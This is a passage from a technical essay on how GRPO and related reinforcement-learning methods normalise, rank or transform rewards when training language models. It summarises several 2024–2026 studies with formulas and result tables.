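GRPO update = σ × (average gradient of correct answers − average gradient of incorrect answers).

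Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), a 2025 variant, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Its update has the same direction as GRPO's but is multiplied by σ² instead of σ.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Skewness of rewards | GRPO weight, σ | Dr. GRPO weight, σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.27 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.15 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | −1.15 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
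| 7 | −2.27 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A group with one success has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, therefore gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. A group with one failure has the same weight as a group with one success, so the direction of skew doesn't affect the weights. With pass/fail rewards, the success rate determines both the skewness and the difficulty of a prompt, so comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO can't separate the effect of skewness from that of difficulty.

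With very large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate p, while GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so GRPO weights a small improvement in the success rate by 2 at p = 50%, by 3.3 at 10% or 90%, and by 10 at 1% or 99%.

Small groups weaken this effect because the answers in a small group often all get the same reward, which makes the update zero. At a success rate of 5%, 66% of groups of eight contain only failures, and the average update is 54% of its large-group value. It takes 69 answers per group to reach 95% of the large-group value, compared with 11 at a success rate of 50%.

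Bay and Yearick applied the formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates. Division raised the easiest and hardest problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. With groups of eight, 44% would produce no update. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Each simulated prompt had its own success rate that training could adjust separately, whereas training a language model on one prompt also affects others.

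### Small differences that become large

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a negligible difference in reward into a large advantage. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, show how this happens when developers combine a main reward, such as correctness, with an extra one, such as brevity. They started from GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results.

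Suppose all eight answers are correct, seven have the full length reward, and one falls short by an amount d. Correctness doesn't vary, so it contributes nothing. The long answer's length reward is 7d/8 below the mean, and the sample standard deviation is d/√8. (The sample version divides the squared deviations by 7 instead of 8.) The standardised score is therefore

−(7d/8) / (d/√8) = −7/√8 ≈ −2.47.

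The shortfall d cancels, so the result is the same whether d is 0.01 or 0.5. In another group, four answers are correct and get the full length reward, and four are wrong and get 0 for both rewards. Each wrong answer has a total of −1.87. A correct answer that is very slightly too long therefore scores lower than a wrong answer in the other group.

The skewness of the length rewards is −2.27 whatever the size of d, so it can't be used to judge whether the difference matters. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give −0.009 for a shortfall of 0.01 and −0.44 for one of 0.5. Rounding could also cause the problem. In bfloat16, eight nearly equal scores between 8 and 16 could round to seven identical values and one that is 1/16 lower. Standardising would then give the lower-scored answer −2.47 for a difference that is mostly rounding error.

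Such groups are fairly common late in training. When Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, code, instructions and writing, 16% of the mathematics groups used in the last 20 steps contained only correct answers. Removing the extra rewards raised mathematics results by 7.9 points but lowered writing results by 5.3. The removal affected every group, so the 7.9-point gain does not isolate the harm from tiny differences.

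Leng and colleagues instead kept the division and adjusted the standardised extra scores. Their default method never gives an answer a lower extra score than one with a smaller main reward, and it gives the same extra score to all answers with the maximum main reward. On all three models they tested, it did better on average than seven existing methods, and better than removing the extra rewards.

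### Experiments without division

Three other groups of researchers trained models with and without division by each group's standard deviation. The results depended on the kind of reward.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight answers per prompt and scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model. They tested plain GRPO and two versions that multiply the reward by a measure of how much an answer differs from the others, one in wording and the other in meaning. Each cell in the table gives the result with division, then without.

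| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | ArenaHard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers, NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% / 52.6% | 61.1% / 68.1% | 2.08 / 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% / 53.8% | 65.3% / 71.9% | 2.79 / 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% / 55.2% | 69.7% / 68.8% | 3.35 / 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results, and the one decline was well within the margin of error. The researchers attribute this to noise in the rewards. Suppose the quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the reward model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to both. Noise makes up 8% of the reward variance on the first prompt and 90% on the second. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, advantages on the second prompt are about a third as large as on the first. Division makes them equally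 large, so the model learns much more from noise.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the amount of noise or the skewness. Li and colleagues also report that division made little difference in mathematics, where rewards were noise-free and either 0 or 1. Pass/fail rewards are often very skewed, so if division were harmful whenever rewards are skewed, it should have done harm there too.

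### Probability forecasts

In forecasting, dividing rewards by their standard deviation can cause a bias even without noise or skewness. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search the news and estimate the probabilities of future events. The reward was a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected reward for reporting the true probability. One such rule is the negative Brier score, which is the negated sum of squared differences between the forecast and the outcome.

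All the forecasts in a group concern the same event, so they all have the same outcome. If the forecasts cluster around 80%, a small change in the forecast changes the reward four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The standard deviation of the rewards is therefore also four times as large in that case, and dividing by it removes the difference.

Ye and colleagues prove that, with large groups, standardising has the same effect on the immediate update as replacing the true probability q(k) of each outcome k with one proportional to

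q(k) / (standard deviation of rewards when k happens).

Suppose the true probability is 80% and the forecasts are close to it. The weights are 0.8/1 for the event happening and 0.2/4 for it not happening, so training pushes the forecasts towards 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05) ≈ 94%. As the forecasts rise, the ratio of the standard deviations grows and the target rises too, so in this example training keeps pushing the model towards certainty. With more than two outcomes, the bias can also make forecasts less confident.

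The calculation works even if the rewards for each outcome are perfectly symmetric, so the cause is the difference in scale between outcomes, and this experiment is not evidence about skewness.

The training runs agreed with the theory. The researchers compared runs with and without division, using the Brier score as the reward in one pair and the logarithmic score in the other. They tested saved versions of each model on a set of 230 events with several forecast dates. With division, the models became overconfident and both scores got progressively worse, although the outcome they rated most likely was correct about as often as before.

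### Fractional rewards in a recommender

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that division could help. They trained models to answer Reddit requests for films, books or music with a ranked list of 20 titles. Several people had replied to many of the requests, so they compared two ways of combining the suggestions. A title's union reward is 1 if anyone suggested it and 0 otherwise, while its averaged reward is the fraction of people who suggested it.

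This experiment applied GRPO at each position in the list, comparing eight lists at a time. With the union reward, a group with any variation has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weights of groups by a factor of at most 1.51. With the averaged reward, the factor can be much larger. If one list names a film that 1 of 40 people suggested and the other seven get zero reward, its reward is 0.025 but its advantage is +2.65. Its advantage would be the same if all 40 people had suggested the film.

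One training run with the averaged reward, on Llama-3.2-3B, failed. After about 850 steps, the model's KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.6 to 47. But this run had no control for list length. With length control, training with the averaged reward proceeded normally on the smaller Qwen3.5-2B.

On Qwen3.5-2B, the researchers also compared dividing by each group's standard deviation with dividing by the whole batch's, which treats all groups alike. The table shows the percentage of people's suggestions that appeared in the model's list.

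| Reward | Division by group | Division by batch |
|---|---|---|
| One person's suggestions at a time | 20.97% | 20.43% |
| Averaged over people | 22.53% | 21.95% |
| Union | 22.53% | 21.84% |

Division by group improved results for all three rewards by 0.5 to 0.7 points. With the union reward, it made no clear difference on larger models. The failed run used a different model and no length control, so fractional rewards may not have been the only cause. The researchers again point to the scale of the rewards as a possible cause. A group with a lone reward of 0.025 has the same skewness as a group with a lone reward of 1.

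### Replacing standardised scores with ranks

Replacing rewards with their ranks directly changes the shape of their distribution. Ajayi and Mitra (2026) tested ranks in *HumorGen*, on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes jokes. They generated 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts and rated them by having a larger language model compare every pair of jokes for the same prompt. After they standardised the ratings within each prompt, the results were strongly right-skewed, with a median advantage of −0.479.

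The experiments tested two ways to remove the skew. Clipping the top two ratings for each prompt before standardising left the median at −0.479. Replacing the ratings with ranks, spaced evenly from +1 for the best joke to −1 for the worst, gave a median of 0.

The model trained on standardised ratings did better than the one trained on ranks. In pairwise comparisons of jokes about 50 news headlines, it had a rating of 1,094 (95% interval 1,061 to 1,122), compared with 955 (930 to 988). Both were below the starting model's 1,145. Among versions that wrote out their reasoning before the joke, the ratings were closer, at 957 for the model trained on standardised ratings and 950 for the one trained on ranks, with overlapping intervals. The published ratings do not include a model trained on clipped scores.

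Ajayi and Mitra conclude that making the advantages symmetric discards useful information about quality. But the ranks also had a smaller standard deviation, 0.602 compared with 1 for the standardised ratings. The model is trained to imitate all 24 jokes, with weights proportional to exp(advantage), so a smaller spread makes the weights more equal. The best joke always has 7.4 times the weight of the worst when ranks are used, while a joke at +2 has 20 times the weight of one at −1 when standardised ratings are used. Dividing the ranks by 0.602 would separate the effect of shape from that of scale.

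The median itself can't explain the difference. The weights for each prompt add up to 1, so adding 0.479 to every advantage would leave them unchanged. All the weights are positive, so the method, unlike GRPO, never directly lowers a joke's probability. The method is closer to exponential tilting of a pool of 24 answers, so the results may not apply to GRPO.

The length of the upper tail is also unclear. The median advantage was −0.479, but only 50.5% of the advantages were negative, so hardly any were between −0.479 and 0, which suggests two clusters with a gap between them. If a few outstanding jokes had caused the skew, clipping the top two should have changed the median.

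### What ranks discard

Like percentiles, ranks discard the distances between scores. In the earlier group of eight, the worst answer has the same rank whether it scores −2 or −10. This keeps one failure from shrinking the differences between the other answers, but training then penalises a disastrous answer no more than a slightly poor one.

Ranking also exaggerates tiny differences. Eight answers with almost identical scores still get ranks from −1 to +1 if there are no ties.

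Converting pass/fail rewards to ranks doesn't change their skewness. If tied answers share their average rank, one success among eight gets +1 and each failure gets −0.14, but the skewness is still +2.27. The same is true of any increasing transformation, because the skewness of a distribution with only two values depends only on the share of answers at each value and which value is higher.

### Converting scores to percentiles before training

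An answer's rank depends on the other answers in its group. A developer can instead replace each score with its percentile u among a larger sample of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt.

*InfAlign* (2024) and Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (2025), which trains models on rewards for individual answers, both convert rewards to percentiles within each prompt. Without ties, the percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so they have a skewness of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.29.

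Exponential tilting then multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by

β·exp(βu) / (exp(β) − 1).

With β = 5, the average answer moves from the 50th to the 81st percentile at a KL of 0.65 nats, and no answer becomes more than about 5 times as likely as before. These figures are the same for every prompt, unlike those for raw scores at a fixed β.

The constant in the formula also simplifies training. With raw scores, the tilted probability of an answer depends on the average of exp(β × reward) over all possible answers to the prompt, which is hard to estimate. With percentiles, that average is always (exp(β) − 1)/β. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization uses this constant to calculate a target for each answer's change in log-probability, so it doesn't need to compare pairs of answers. With β = 5, an answer at the 95th percentile should become 3.9 times as likely, and one at the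 50th percentile 0.41 times as likely.

The percentiles are uniform only for answers from the reference policy. Once training reaches the tilted policy with β = 5, the answers cluster near the top percentiles, and the skewness of their percentiles is about −1.5. If GRPO standardises these percentiles within each group, its rewards are again left-skewed.

### Choosing a new shape

After converting scores to percentiles, developers can transform them to give the rewards a different distribution. *InfAlign* chooses the transformation to suit how people will use the model. For a model that will later run with best-of-n, it uses an exponential function of the percentile u, such as exp(5u), which has a skewness of +1.53 on every prompt.

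Tilting by exp(5u) mainly favours the very best answers, which makes sense for best-of-n, where only the best of several answers counts. With β = 0.02, it gives an answer at the top of the distribution 19 times as much weight as one at the bottom, but gives an answer in the middle only 1.25 times as much. If tilting by u gave the top answer the same 19-fold advantage, the middle answer would get 4.4 times as much weight as the bottom one.

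A logarithm does the opposite. The reward log u has the left-skewed exponential shape, for which tilting can reproduce best-of-n exactly, as shown earlier.

Wang and colleagues (2024) use a transformation that needs only one reference score for each prompt:

transformed reward = log(sigmoid(r − r_ref)) = −log(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the transformed reward is the log-probability that an annotator prefers the answer to one that scores r_ref. Scores far below r_ref stay almost the same distance apart, while scores far above it are squeezed together just below 0. For example, scores of −2, 0 and 2 relative to r_ref become −2.13, −0.69 and −0.13. If the three are equally likely, their skewness changes from 0 to −0.47.

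The resulting shape depends on the original scores and on r_ref. If r_ref is far above all the scores, the transformation is nearly a straight line and hardly changes the skewness. If the scores follow a logistic distribution with scale 1, centred on r_ref, the sigmoid gives each score's percentile u. The transformed reward is then log u, which has a skewness of −2.

Under tilting, the transformed reward multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to

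sigmoid(r − r_ref)^β.

With β = 1, an answer 10 points above r_ref gets a factor less than 1% larger than one 5 points above it. With raw rewards, its factor would be 148 times as large. But an answer 5 points below r_ref still gets about 147 times the factor of one 10 points below. The policy therefore moves away from bad answers but gains little from extreme scores, and the tilted distribution exists however heavy the upper tail is.

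Wang and colleagues also proposed the transformation because it is useful for combining rewards. Making a very harmless answer even more harmless adds almost nothing to the total, so extra harmlessness can't make up for a low helpfulness score.

Percentiles and the log-sigmoid both reduce the influence of extreme proxy scores, but neither changes the order of the answers, so a bad answer that gets the reward model's highest score still has the highest transformed reward.
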